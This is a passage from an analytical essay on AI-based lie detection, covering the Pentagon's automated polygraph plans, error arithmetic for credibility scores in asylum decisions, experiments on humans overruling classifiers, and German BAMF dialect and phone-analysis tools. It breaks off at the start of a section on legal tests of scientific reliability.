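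In 2023, before this request, the Pentagon picked Presage Technologies and Altec Research to develop prototypes. Presage says it needs only ordinary cameras to read a person's pulse and breathing, and Altec's prototype tracks head movement, facial skin temperature and pore activity. The 2008 JASON panel examined similar ideas, including thermal imaging and eye tracking, and found that most were unproven for detecting deception and none were mature. Cameras have improved greatly since then, so the panel's doubts about the hardware may be out of date, but better hardware would still not show why someone's heart was beating faster.

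The Pentagon's call for proposals made this problem harder to notice by requesting sensors "validated against current CA [credibility assessment] measures", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Defense Department moving to automate polygraph processes*. A camera could pass by reporting the same heart rate as the polygraph's own sensor, even if nobody had tested whether it could detect lies.

The call also asked for a complete system that performs better than current methods, but comparing it with the polygraph cannot show that it does. If the new system passes someone whom the polygraph fails, testers must know whether that person lied to tell which result is right. According to Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, universities including Columbia and Maryland would check that the prototypes met healthcare standards, the Pentagon's AI ethics principles and its rules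 for accreditation. A device could meet all of these requirements without being able to detect deception.

Machine-learning scoring might improve on an examiner who reads the charts by hand. In 2003 the Council thought computers could in theory use more of the recording and weigh the signals better, but it expected only a modest gain in accuracy and found that nobody had yet demonstrated one.

The Pentagon's plans once seemed to go beyond bodily signals. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that declassified slides and earlier official statements described AI tools being prepared as of July to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. National security lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that these methods lacked scientific support and would compound errors. In a response to Defense News, published there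 in October, DCSA said that active research on modernising the polygraph did not include generative AI, large language models, facial action coding (the systematic labelling of facial movements), micro-expression analysis or vocal analysis. It added that the Pentagon would keep monitoring new methods in case they became useful.

Dropping voice and micro-expression analysis fits the evidence. But the statement did not cover other AI models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. A conventional text classifier such as VeriPol is neither generative nor a large language model, so the Pentagon could build one without contradicting the statement. The exclusions also don't cover eye tracking or the use of machine learning to score heart rate, breathing and sweat. DCSA had not responded to an earlier request from MIT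 Technology Review for details of the programme, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), and it remained unclear which technologies the agency would use.

*Media Monitor* also quotes several academic critics. Sophie van der Zee of Erasmus University in Rotterdam says that "if you know how it works, you can beat it". This may be less true of a system that combines many signals than of a polygraph, but the Pentagon could find out by telling some test subjects how the system works. Marion Oswald, a law professor, fears that officials will use the new tools more as a psychological prop than as science.

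The Pentagon's use of the existing polygraph helps explain her concern. About 50 officers on the Joint Staff took tests during a search for the source of press leaks, and CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that they included some of the highest-ranking officials in the US military. O'Neill (2026), in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, draws on a 27-year CIA career to warn against the certainty that such tests can seem to offer. The accuracy research is more relevant to leak investigations than to general vetting because a leak is a specific incident. But most of the studies used mock crimes, in which few participants risked their careers.

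### A test that could settle a vendor's claim

Customs checks would be a good place to test a border kiosk, because some travellers have real reasons to lie and officers can find out who did. Every traveller would answer the kiosk's questions about undeclared cash or goods. Officers would then search a random sample of travellers without seeing the kiosk's scores. If 1% of travellers were lying, 20,000 thorough searches would find about 200 liars. Testers would have to exclude travellers whose bags someone else might have packed, since those travellers may have answered honestly but incorrectly.

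The vendor would hand over frozen software with a fixed cut-off before the trial, and the software's training data could not include any of the travellers. An independent team would run the trial and publish the results whether or not they favoured the vendor.

The team should report errors separately by sex, skin colour, language and age, and for people with conditions that affect the face, eyes or movement. If a kiosk wrongly flagged 20% of truthful people in one group and 10% in another, the team would need about 200 truthful people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of 20,000 travellers would easily include enough truthful people from most groups, but too few liars to compare how many the kiosk catches in each group. With ten equal groups, there would be only about 20 liars in each.

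A good result would support using the kiosk for customs declarations. To sell it for asylum interviews, a vendor would need a separate trial with people describing frightening events through an interpreter, and it would be much harder to establish who had lied.

The customs trial should also include two comparisons. Experienced officers without a kiosk should choose which travellers they would search, to show whether the software improves on their judgement. Some travellers should also meet a sham kiosk that looks the same but measures nothing. If they admit to carrying undeclared goods as often as travellers who use the real kiosk, the admissions come from belief in the machine, and an agency could get the same effect with a sham kiosk for as long as people believed in it.

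## Estimating how many people a system would wrongly disbelieve

To estimate how many truthful people it would disbelieve, an asylum authority needs to know not only the system's accuracy but also how many claimants lie and what officials do with the scores.

### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose 10,000 people claim asylum and 20% of them give accounts that are deceptive on some material point. A system classifies the transcripts with a sensitivity and specificity of 74.4% each. Loconte and colleagues estimated this figure as the average accuracy of text classifiers, and using it for both rates is a simplification. It is also generous to the system, because few of those classifiers were tested on anything like asylum testimony.

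The system flags 1,488 of the 2,000 false accounts (0.744 × 2,000) and misses 512. It also wrongly flags 2,048 of the 8,000 true accounts (0.256 × 8,000). In total, it flags 3,536 accounts, and 42% of those flags are correct.

| Who judges | Share of accounts that are false | False accounts flagged | True accounts flagged | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | 5% | 372 | 2,432 | 13% |
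| System | 20% | 1,488 | 2,048 | 42% |
| System | 50% | 3,720 | 1,280 | 74% |
| Unaided people | 20% | 940 | 3,120 | 23% |

The last row uses Bond and DePaulo's averages for human judges, who recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths. On these numbers, the system catches 548 more liars than unaided people do and wrongly flags 1,072 fewer truthful claimants. Anyone who objects to the 2,048 truthful claimants it still wrongly flags has to say what would replace the system. But the last row is not an estimate of how well adjudicators do now, because they can question claimants and check documents.

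Not all of the 2,048 would be wrongly denied, because some truthful claimants are not refugees, but disbelief often decides the claim. *Toward 'fair, transparent and protection-sensitive' credibility judgments* (Evans Cameron, 2019) describes her analysis of hundreds of Canadian rejections. About 85% contained a negative credibility finding, and credibility was the only live issue in about 75% of those.

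### The missing base rate

All three base rates in the table are assumptions, because nobody knows how many asylum claimants lie about something material. Congress's auditor, GAO, reported in 2015 that neither USCIS nor the agency that runs the US immigration courts had assessed fraud risks across the asylum process. In Senate testimony, GAO (2026) repeated a 2022 finding that USCIS had assessed fraud risks for only a few immigration benefits and had no process for assessing them regularly.

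*Asylum Fraud and Immigration Court Absentia Rates*, a fact sheet from the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group, points out that US agencies very rarely terminate asylum status for fraud. The termination rate is at best a minimum for the fraud rate, since agencies can terminate only the cases they discover. Refusal rates don't measure fraud either, because they record what adjudicators believed.

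A developer could work out the base rate from the share of accounts that the system flags only if someone had already measured the system's error rates on asylum claimants, which would require the ground truth that is so hard to obtain. The arithmetic that tested the 57% estimate for VeriPol would turn a flag rate of 35.4% into a base rate of 20%. That assumes the system wrongly flags 25.6% of truthful claimants. If it wrongly flags 30% of them, perhaps because they speak through interpreters, the same flag rate would imply a base rate of only 12%.

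### How far a flag should move an adjudicator

A flag has a likelihood ratio, just as a contradiction between interviews does. For this system it is 0.744 / 0.256, or about 2.9. To update a belief, the adjudicator multiplies:

odds of a lie after the flag = odds before × 2.9.

At a base rate of 20%, the prior odds that someone is lying are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.9 gives odds of about 0.73, or a probability of 42%, as in the table. For unaided people the ratio is 0.47 / 0.39, or 1.2, so their suspicion is only weak evidence of lying.

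The starting odds reflect how much the adjudicator trusts claimants in general. Evans Cameron gives the example of a stranger who says that her birthday is 5 September. The prior chance of that was 1 in 365, yet nearly everyone would believe her, because she has no reason to lie. If 1% of people lie about their birthdays and pick a wrong date at random, her statement is still 99% likely to be true, because a liar was no more likely to pick 5 September than any other wrong date. An unlikely event is therefore not in itself evidence of a lie. Evans Cameron says that refugee claimants do have a reason to lie, so adjudicators trust them less from the start, and the improbable things that happened to them then count against them.

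### Which mistake is worse

Statistics cannot settle whether a 42% chance of a lie is enough to disbelieve someone. *Artificial intelligence for a reduction of false denials in refugee claims* (Evans Cameron, Goldfarb and Morris, 2020) compares this to deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain. The right choice depends on how much you mind getting wet compared with carrying the umbrella.

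Suppose a false denial is *k* times as bad as a mistaken grant, and *p* is the probability that the account is false. Disbelieving risks a harm of *k*(1 − *p*), and believing risks a harm of *p*. Disbelief is the better choice only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If *k* is 10, the adjudicator needs a probability above 10/11 (91%) that the claimant is lying, which is odds of 10 to 1. A flag multiplies the odds by only 2.9, so the odds before the flag must be above 3.4 to 1. That means over 77% of claimants would have to be lying.

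| How bad a false denial is, compared with a mistaken grant | Disbelieve only above | Share of claimants who must already be lying for a flag to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally bad | 50% | 26% |
| 5 times as bad | 83% | 63% |
| 10 times as bad | 91% | 77% |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | 97% |

At a base rate of 20%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of at least 40 to justify disbelief when *k* is 10. A system that still caught 74.4% of liars would therefore have to wrongly flag fewer than 2% of truthful people, or about 150 of the 8,000 instead of 2,048.

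This calculation assumes that everyone who is disbelieved is refused, and that nobody who lies is entitled to protection. Neither is always true. The union organiser who hid his route was still a refugee, and disbelieving people like him adds to the harm of acting on a flag. Disbelieving a truthful person does less harm if their claim would have failed anyway.

Blackstone's maxim is the common-law principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Evans Cameron thinks refugee law needs its own maxim for similar reasons. A false denial has some of the most serious consequences in law, and claimants are unusually vulnerable litigants.

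Evans Cameron also argues from the structure of refugee law. A person becomes a refugee on meeting the Convention's definition, whether or not any state recognises her as one, whereas an innocent person convicted of a crime is guilty in law until another court overturns the verdict. The Convention also forbids states to send refugees back to persecution (non-refoulement), so a state that refuses a refugee by mistake and deports her has broken the Convention, however careful its adjudicator was. Because no state can promise never to make mistakes, Evans Cameron reads the rule as requiring states to design procedures that err in the claimant's favour.

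The argument supports treating a false denial as worse than a false acceptance, but it doesn't establish how much worse. openDemocracy's *Could artificial intelligence improve decision-making in refugee cases?* describes a false denial as worse "by orders of magnitude". Evans Cameron prefers to say only that it is much worse, because lawyers have argued about Blackstone's ratio for so long. An adjudicator can work with "much worse", but a developer cannot avoid a number, since any rule for acting on flags implies one. An authority that disbelieved all 3,536 flagged claimants would wrongly disbelieve 2,048 truthful people to catch 1,488 liars. That makes sense only if disbelieving a truthful person is less than 0.73 times as bad as believing a liar.

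According to Evans Cameron's *The failures of a 'model' system*, in Forced Migration Review, Canada's Federal Court judges are divided between those who mainly fear sending refugees home to persecution and those who mainly fear giving people a benefit they don't deserve. Anderson's review of Evans Cameron's 2018 book, *Refugee Law's Fact-Finding Crisis*, explains that the second group sees refugee law as no different from other areas of law, so they think a claimant who leaves the decision-maker in doubt should lose like any other litigant.

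Guarding against false claims also has practical benefits. UNHCR's *Resettlement Handbook* says that the agency's ability to protect people depends on the integrity of its procedures. Forced Migration Review's *Ethical dilemmas posed by unethical behaviour by persons of concern* adds that fraud can damage the quality of aid programmes and their accountability to donors and refugees. Fraud is most serious in resettlement, where places are limited and a successful lie may take one from someone in danger. The harm is more diffuse in asylum, where recognising one person does not normally use up another's place. But if voters come to think that most asylum claims are false, they may support laws that keep out genuine refugees too.

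These are good reasons to count a mistaken grant as a real harm, and they might bring *k* well below 10. But at a base rate of 20%, a flag alone would not justify disbelief even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

*k* can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Evans Cameron (2019) argues in *The Battle for the Wrong Mistake* that adjudicators' preferences depend partly on which harm is more vivid to them, and that recent Canadian politics, beginning with immigration minister Jason Kenney's reforms, shows how people can manipulate those preferences. An adjudicator who decides on the balance of probabilities is in effect using a *k* of 1. If she already thinks there is a 30% chance that a claimant is lying, a flag raises it to 55%, and she disbelieves him. With a *k* of 10, she would still believe him.

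### Putting an official in between

Agencies usually say that the software only advises and an official decides. If officials could spot the system's mistakes, far fewer than 2,048 truthful people would be wrongly disbelieved. Psychologists and economists have tested with volunteers whether people can spot such mistakes.

In *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020) collected 1,640 statements about people's plans for the coming week. Truthful participants described their own plans, while liars had to present someone else's plans as their own. A classifier trained on 80% of the statements, using counts of different types of words, correctly classified about 69% of the rest.

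Then 586 people used a slider to rate statements from the test set, from certainly truthful to certainly deceptive. One group worked without the classifier. For the other two groups, the slider started at the classifier's score. One of these groups could move it anywhere, and the other could move it by only ten points out of 100.

People working alone were right 50% of the time, and those who saw the classifier's score and could overrule it were right 51% of the time. The second group corrected 51 of the classifier's 95 mistakes but reversed 114 of its 215 correct answers, about as many as they would have by chance. People with limited freedom to change the classifier's answer were right 67% of the time, mainly because of that limit.

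Letting people overrule the classifier did not improve accuracy when the classifier was unsure. On the 180 statements where its probability was between 40% and 60%, the classifier was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people free to overrule it.

In the second experiment, reported in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), participants wrote one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. They were guaranteed a bonus only if nobody accused them of lying. A language model trained on the statements was right 66.9% of the time, recognising 81% of the lies but only 53% of the truths.

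Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned £0.50 for a correct verdict. There were four groups of 510:

- Judges with no algorithm accused 19% of authors.
- Judges who automatically saw its prediction accused 30%.
- Judges who could buy the prediction for £0.05 accused 32%. About a third bought it, and these buyers accused 58%.
- Judges who could ask for the prediction but never received it accused 23%.

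Judges who asked for a prediction but didn't get one accused 28% of authors, not reliably more than the 21% among those who didn't ask. So the buyers probably weren't much more suspicious to begin with, and the prediction itself probably led them to accuse more. When the prediction was "lie", 85% of buyers accused the author, compared with 40% of the judges who saw it without asking. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that consulting an algorithm may make accusers feel less accountable.

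More accusations do not necessarily mean more false ones. The published percentages imply that judges without the algorithm wrongly accused 58 of 255 truthful authors and caught 40 liars. Judges who automatically saw its prediction wrongly accused 61 truthful authors and caught 94 liars. Those who could buy the prediction wrongly accused 79 and caught 83. The rise from 58 to 79 is only just larger than chance would readily explain, so another team should repeat the comparison. If the result holds, an agency may do more harm by letting officials choose when to consult a score than by showing it in every case.

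The next table applies the error rates from both experiments to the 10,000 claimants, 2,000 of whom are lying. Doing so assumes that people would behave the same way with fewer liars and much higher stakes, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not predict what would happen in an asylum office.

| Who decides | Liars disbelieved | Truthful people disbelieved | Disbelieved people who lied |
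| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kleinberg and Verschuere: classifier | 1,520 | 3,200 | 32% |
| People alone | 480 | 1,760 | 21% |
| People free to overrule | 500 | 1,920 | 21% |
| People limited to ten points | 1,200 | 2,080 | 37% |
| von Schenk and colleagues: algorithm | 1,620 | 3,760 | 30% |
| People alone | 310 | 1,820 | 15% |
| People shown the prediction | 740 | 1,910 | 28% |
| People able to buy it | 650 | 2,480 | 21% |

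People who overruled Kleinberg and Verschuere's classifier made its judgments much less accurate overall. They would still wrongly disbelieve 1,280 fewer truthful claimants than the classifier alone, because they disbelieved fewer people altogether. This is poor protection, since only 21% of the people they disbelieved would be liars, compared with 20% if claimants were picked at random.

The group limited to ten points did better on this measure than the classifier, though slightly less accurate overall. Its area under the curve was almost the same (0.74 against 0.75), so participants had not become better at telling lies from truths. They had in effect raised the cut-off for calling someone a liar, which a developer could do by changing one number.

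### Why the pair needs its own test

A more accurate system may not solve the problem if people make the final judgment. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people a fictitious classifier's predictions for ten statements each, about events such as operations and car accidents. Some people saw a classifier that was right 89% of the time, and others saw one that was right 54% of the time. The more accurate classifier had an area under the curve of 0.90 alone, which fell to 0.76 when people made the final judgment. The less accurate one scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people, a difference that could be due to chance.

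Participants' judgments differed most from the classifier's when it predicted with high confidence that someone had lied. This may be partly arithmetic, because anyone who ignores a prediction and answers near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme score than from a moderate one. But participants resisted predictions of lying much more than predictions of truth, which fits the tendency to believe people. PsyPost's *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* notes that the task was hypothetical and that participants were not rewarded for accuracy.

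Asylum officials might do the opposite. The volunteers in these experiments mostly started by trusting people, while experts in earlier research were more suspicious than other people. A suspicious official could follow the system when it flags someone and overrule it when it doesn't. If an official acted on every flag in the original example and also disbelieved 20% of the unflagged truthful claimants, the number of truthful people disbelieved would rise from 2,048 to 3,238. This increase can't be calculated from separate accuracy figures for the official and the system, because it depends on which cases they disagree about and whose judgment prevails.

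An authority could test a system by giving its own adjudicators files in which outside evidence has settled an important fact. Each adjudicator would see the system's score for a random half of the files. The authority would compare how many truthful claimants the adjudicators disbelieved with and without the score. It should present the score the way officials would see it in practice, since the score affected volunteers differently when it appeared automatically than when they asked for it. The volunteers had no training in which cues are useful and could not ask questions, so trained adjudicators may well do better.

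### When agreement is not corroboration

If a system flags a transcript and an official also finds it unconvincing, she will probably feel surer than the flag or her own reading alone would justify. How much surer she should be depends on whether she noticed something the system missed.

If the official is exactly as accurate as the system and their errors are independent, both will disbelieve 0.744², or 55%, of false accounts but only 0.256², or 6.6%, of true ones. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of about 8.4, and at a base rate of 20% it raises the probability of a lie to 68%. If both instead simply disbelieve accounts with little detail, and so pick out the same people, their agreement has the same likelihood ratio as one flag, 2.9, and the probability stays at 42%. In both cases the file would record that a human and a machine had separately found the account not credible.

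If wrongly denying a claim is ten times as bad as wrongly accepting one, and the base rate of false claims is 20%, it would take four independent flags, all pointing to deception, to justify disbelief. Two text classifiers trained on the same statements are not independent, and neither is a second official who has read the first one's reasons. An official's judgment will probably overlap more with the score if she sees the score before forming a view. Recording her view first would at least show whether the score had changed it, though her view and the score might still be based on the same lack of detail in the statement.

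A fingerprint match or a prison register is much closer to independent evidence, because its errors have different causes. A medical report can be too, but only if the official assesses it separately from the doubt it might explain. In *The Wrong Mistake*, a chapter of her 2018 book, Evans Cameron describes Canadian decision-makers who disbelieved claimants' accounts of trauma because their testimony was poor. They then set aside evidence that trauma can impair testimony, reasoning that these claimants had not suffered any. The Federal Court called this "circular and illogical reasoning" and compared it to rejecting a diagnosis because of the symptoms. An official could make the same mistake by treating a flag as a reason to dismiss a psychologist's letter that explains why the account is vague.

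## Choosing narrower claims that can be tested

A fingerprint match is useful to an adjudicator because it supports a narrow claim, that the same person gave prints in two places, and testers can measure how often such matches are wrong. Developers could likewise build tools that check whether a passport is forged or an interpreter mistranslated an answer, rather than whether a claimant is credible. Testers can establish the right answers to these narrower questions without knowing whether anybody lied, but an official still has to decide what the answers mean for the claimant's case.

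| Narrow claim | How testers could learn the truth | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This person speaks Iraqi Arabic | Record people whose background is documented | Nationality, and whether the person lied |
| This passport is forged | Use passports already known to be genuine or forged | Why the holder needed it |
| This phone was in Damascus in May | Use phones whose movements are known | Who was carrying it |
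| This statement conflicts with a country report | Have experts compare the two | Whether the report is right |
| The interpreter mistranslated this answer | Have other translators work from a recording | Whether the answer was true |
| This transcript contains 11 names, dates and places | Have trained people count them separately | Why there are so few |

### The German dialect tool

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS since 2017 to estimate which dialect a claimant speaks. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, BAMF introduced it partly because of a scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by pretending to be Syrian.

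Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), by Juliane Beck, describes the procedure for claimants over 14 who have no reliable identity papers. An official dials an internal number, and the claimant describes a picture for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with statistical models of each dialect and returns probabilities, such as 85% Gulf Arabic, 10% Levantine and 5% Maghrebi. It also covers Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic, Dari and Farsi. BAMF stopped using it for Pashto in April 2023.

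A 2022 answer to parliament from the German federal government, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, gives recognition rates for dialect recognition software of about 85% for the Arabic dialects, 73% for Dari and Farsi, and 78% for Pashto. A 2023 answer, *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge*, puts the Arabic rate at 87%. These rates come from tests of the language models. The government says there is no error rate for the reports that officials receive in real cases, because each report is only an indication of origin. Officials still need to know how often these indications are wrong.

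Some of the errors may be unavoidable. Mark Liberman directs the American consortium that supplies most of the training data. He told AlgorithmWatch (*The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*) that sharply distinguishing spoken Farsi, Dari and Pashto is probably "pretty much hopeless", though he stressed that he is no expert on these languages.

The government publishes how often a report fails to support what the claimant said, and the share was between 19% and 24% in each period from 2020 to mid-2023. If the tool wrongly contradicts 15% of truthful claimants and catches everyone who gives a false origin, it would contradict 22% of all claimants when about 8% had given a false origin. In that case, 63% of the people it contradicted would have told the truth.

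A single error rate clearly doesn't fit every nationality. In the first half of 2022, reports failed to support the claims of only 3% of people who said they were Moroccan, so the tool can hardly have been wrong about 15% of the truthful ones. The figure for people who said they were Syrian was 29%. More people may falsely claim to be Syrian, since Syrians often receive protection, or the tool may make more mistakes about real Syrians. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

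For Yemenis, the share rose from 8.7% in 2021 to 72.2% in the first half of 2022. More lying is unlikely to explain such a large rise within months. The groups may have been very small, since 2 of 23 people and 13 of 18 would give these percentages. BAMF had also retrained its Arabic models in 2021, and none of the five covers Yemeni Arabic specifically. Whatever the cause, an official who treated these reports as evidence of lying would have started to disbelieve most Yemenis.

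BAMF could test the tool properly without much difficulty by recording claimants who have valid passports and reporting the errors separately by region and time spent abroad. A technical university in Nuremberg evaluated the tool in 2024, but as of June 2026 BAMF had not published the results.

### A border dialect and a childhood abroad

Suppose a woman says she is Syrian. She was born in a town near the Iraqi border, and her family moved to Baghdad when she was five. The tool, which is right 85% of the time, reports an 80% probability of Iraqi Arabic and 15% of Levantine, the dialect it associates with Syria. An official who concludes that she is lying has to make several inferences:

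1. Her recording resembles the Iraqi samples more than the Levantine ones.
2. She therefore speaks Iraqi Arabic.
3. She therefore grew up among Iraqis.
4. She is therefore not Syrian.
5. She knows this and lied about it.
6. Her account of persecution is therefore false too.

The 85% is evidence only for the second step. The tool may well be right about her dialect, and the third step is also true because she grew up in Baghdad, as she said. The result supports that part of her account. The fourth step is wrong because moving to Iraq as a child did not change her nationality.

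The same result would be stronger evidence against someone who claimed to have spent his whole life in Damascus. If 85% of Iraqis posing as Syrians receive an "Iraqi" result, and 15% of real Syrians do, the likelihood ratio is 5.7. An official who began with a 10% suspicion should raise it to 39%. But among real Syrians who grew up in Baghdad, perhaps 75% would receive an "Iraqi" result. For the woman, the ratio is then only 0.85/0.75, or 1.13, and the suspicion rises from 10% to 11%. (The 10% and 75% are invented, but nobody has published the real figures.)

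The official should therefore ask where she lived and whom she spoke to at home. BAMF says its staff use the reports this way. In exceptional cases BAMF can also commission a language expert, who works from a new recording. Her nationality determines which country the official must consider when assessing the risk of return, so an official who wrongly treats her as Iraqi might never ask what would happen to her in Syria.

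Beck points out that it is hard for the software to classify people from border regions, speakers of minority dialects and people with long migration routes. BAMF can't easily exclude them in advance, because it uses the tool when it doesn't know where someone is from.

### Documents, phones and country reports

A forged passport is poor evidence about whether its holder was persecuted, because someone whose government refuses to issue a passport may have to buy a false one. A genuine document can also contain false information. BAMF's guidance mentions documents that an authority issued as a favour, and software that examines only the paper and printing would pass them.

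BAMF also compares new claimants' photographs with those on file to find people who have applied under two names. It does not count wrong matches, although fingerprints from the same people could often show which were wrong.

Another BAMF tool estimates how common an Arabic name is in the country a claimant gives. In the first half of 2023, its reports supported the claimed country in 24% of cases, failed to support it in 27% and gave no usable indication in 49%. More than half of the usable results conflicted with what claimants had said. The dialect tool's results conflicted with only 19% of claims in the same months, mostly for the same kind of claimant. If the dialect results were roughly right, many of the name results were wrong or irrelevant.

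Phone data can be more specific. BAMF's software produces reports that list the countries a phone has exchanged the most calls and messages with, the languages of the messages, location data and account names. It produced 9,625 of these reports in the first half of 2023. A location record can be good evidence of where a phone was, but it may not show where the applicant was, because families share phones and people buy them second-hand. A Syrian whose relatives have all fled to Turkey may have more Turkish than Syrian numbers in her call history. Mrkaja (2025), in *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, reports that BAMF's digital tools have produced few useful results for their high cost.

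Checking statements against country reports is mainly a large search problem. Evans Cameron and colleagues note that the Canadian refugee board's country information can exceed 7,000 pages. Software could find the page that mentions a curfew in a claimant's town, and experts could check whether it had found the right one. If no report mentions the curfew, that may only mean that nobody recorded it. Hertz and colleagues suggest that software could also identify country information that is out of date or relies on questionable sources, which would help officials judge how much to infer when the reports don't mention something.

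In June 2026, Germany's interior ministry (Bundesministerium des Innern) proposed going further. Its draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), would let authorities use software to compare claims with public internet data, but only where they had reasonable doubts about a statement that mattered to the decision. An official would have to assess every result. In July, the cabinet backed the use of AI in asylum processing, with people making the final decision, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026).

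The draft also says software could alert officials to contradictory, incomplete or unusual statements. Testers could check the first two against the file. "Unusual" is much harder to test, because someone has to choose what counts as usual, and people who escape persecution have often had unusual experiences. *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* (Reuter, 2026) reports criticism that the bill provides too little evaluation and transparency. The June draft did require an evaluation at least every five years. The evaluation criteria include faster processing and data protection, but the draft does not mention how often an alert is wrong.

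### Translations and the amount of detail

Hertz and colleagues also propose using multilingual software to find translation errors. To test this, two independent translators could mark the errors in recorded interviews. Testers would then count how many of those errors the software finds and how many correct translations it flags. The test requires a recording in the claimant's own language, because a German transcript alone would not show what the claimant said.

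Finding that "long sticks" had been mistranslated as "long knives" would remove a reason to disbelieve the claimant, though it would not show that he told the truth. A false alarm would also do less harm than a false accusation of lying, since an official could ask a second interpreter to listen to the passage.

Software could also count defined features, such as the names, dates and places in a transcript. It is valid for that task if its counts match those of trained people. A low count still would not be a sign of lying, because trauma or a poor interpreter can leave a true account short of detail. An authority could use the same software more safely to check interviewers, by counting how many of their questions were open, because claimants who are asked only yes-or-no questions have little chance to give detail.

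BAMF already uses software to find one defined feature in asylum interviews, which is information that it may have to report to the security services. The software first looks for key terms, then a language model classifies the surrounding sentences. Officials see the highlighted passages, mark whether each was useful, and can add passages that the software missed. BAMF could use these marks to estimate how often the highlights are wrong, but the government said in 2023 that it recorded no error rate. The estimate would take little effort, though it would be imperfect because officials may overlook the same passages as the software.

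### Tools for checking the decision-maker

Evans Cameron and colleagues propose using AI to make adjudicators less certain. When there are few comparable cases, a well-designed model would give a wide range for the risk of persecution, perhaps from 20% to 80%, which might lead an adjudicator who had felt certain to reconsider.

They warn that under present law this would hurt claimants. Suppose a woman has shown that her ex-husband wants to kill her and could find her, so the only question is whether the police would protect her. In Canada, she has to prove that they would not. An adjudicator who thought the police would probably fail her might see the wide range, decide that the evidence is unclear, and refuse her claim. One who thought the police would protect her would refuse it with or without the added doubt. The doubt can therefore change the outcome only by turning a grant into a refusal.

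Evans Cameron and colleagues would change the rule so that the adjudicator compares the claimant's explanation with the strongest competing one and accepts hers unless the other is decidedly more persuasive. Unclear evidence about the police would then count in her favour. Goldfarb repeats in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Machine learning makes uncertainty visible* that the proposal depends on this kind of legal change.

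The range also needs testing, because it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Evans Cameron and colleagues compare their idea to medical triage, where one AI system gave safe advice in 97% of test cases, compared with 93.1% for doctors. Testers could calculate those figures because an independent judge had set the minimum urgency for each case. In asylum, nobody learns what would have happened to a refugee who was allowed to stay if they had been sent back. A model trained on past decisions would estimate the uncertainty about what adjudicators would decide, rather than about the danger to the refugee. An authority could present that uncertainty honestly, for example by telling an adjudicator that colleagues grant between 20% and 70% of similar claims.

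Hertz and colleagues also propose flagging unusual runs of refusals, and each flag could be checked using the authority's records alone. But long runs are common. If an official refuses 70% of 200 claims a year and the cases arrive in random order, we should expect between one and two runs of at least ten refusals each year by chance. A useful alert would compare, over a longer period, officials who receive similar cases, though it still could not show whose decisions were right.

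The German draft would let authorities analyse their past asylum decisions, but not use the results to assess the behaviour or reliability of individual people. Read literally, this restriction protects officials as well as claimants, so BAMF could discover that one office refuses far more Syrians than another but could not use the analysis to flag the official responsible.

Software could also offer an explanation for each possible outcome before an official decides. For the man who gave two different lengths for his detention by the Taliban, it might offer two explanations, that he rounded the figure differently each time or that he invented the detention. Hertz and colleagues think such prompts might help new adjudicators in particular. An authority could test the prompts as it would test a score, on files where outside evidence has settled an important fact. It would have to count both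 the truthful people and the liars whom officials believed only after seeing the prompts, because a language model can produce a plausible excuse for almost anything.

### When a narrow tool becomes a lie detector

Critics object that officials will treat a narrow result as a verdict on honesty, regardless of the manual's instructions. FIfF, a German association of computing professionals, wrote in 2020 that when the dialect result doesn't match a claimant's stated origin, officials assume the claimant tried to deceive them. AlgorithmWatch says the tool has strongly influenced some cases. This is easy to believe, because dialect is often the only evidence of origin besides the claimant's own statements, and Beck reports that BAMF cannot say exactly how much weight its officials give the result.

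Westerling (2022) argues more generally in *Technology-related Risks to the Right to Asylum* that people place too much confidence in digital data, and that this can increase what an applicant has to prove. The woman who grew up in Baghdad would have to rebut a percentage produced by software that neither she nor the official understands.

BAMF replies that the tools only assist officials. When it presented them, officials told Deutsche Welle (*Refugee agency unveils ID technology*) that the results would show whom to question more thoroughly. The government also says that a dialect result can neither confirm nor refute a claimant's origin. That is a sensible rule, but the objection is about how officials use the results in practice.

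Officials can misuse any evidence, including a fingerprint or their own impression of an accent, but misuse of a narrow tool can at least be measured. BAMF could withhold the dialect report from officials in a random half of cases and compare the refusal rates for claimants whose reports conflict with their stated origin. Suppose officials refuse 40% of these claimants without seeing the report and 70% after seeing it. If the tool's measured error rates justify only a small increase in suspicion, officials are treating the report as a lie detector. BAMF could then limit the report to claimants whose histories the tool can handle, or stop using the tool.

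## Meeting the legal tests of scientific reliability

An authority that wants to use a credibility score may have to persuade a judge that the method works, even if it has performed well in tests. In the EU, the system's developer will also have to document its accuracy. Judges and regulators ask some of the same questions as scientists, but they also consider privacy and fairness, and judges have to reach a decision even when the evidence is limited.

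### The psychologist's report in *F*

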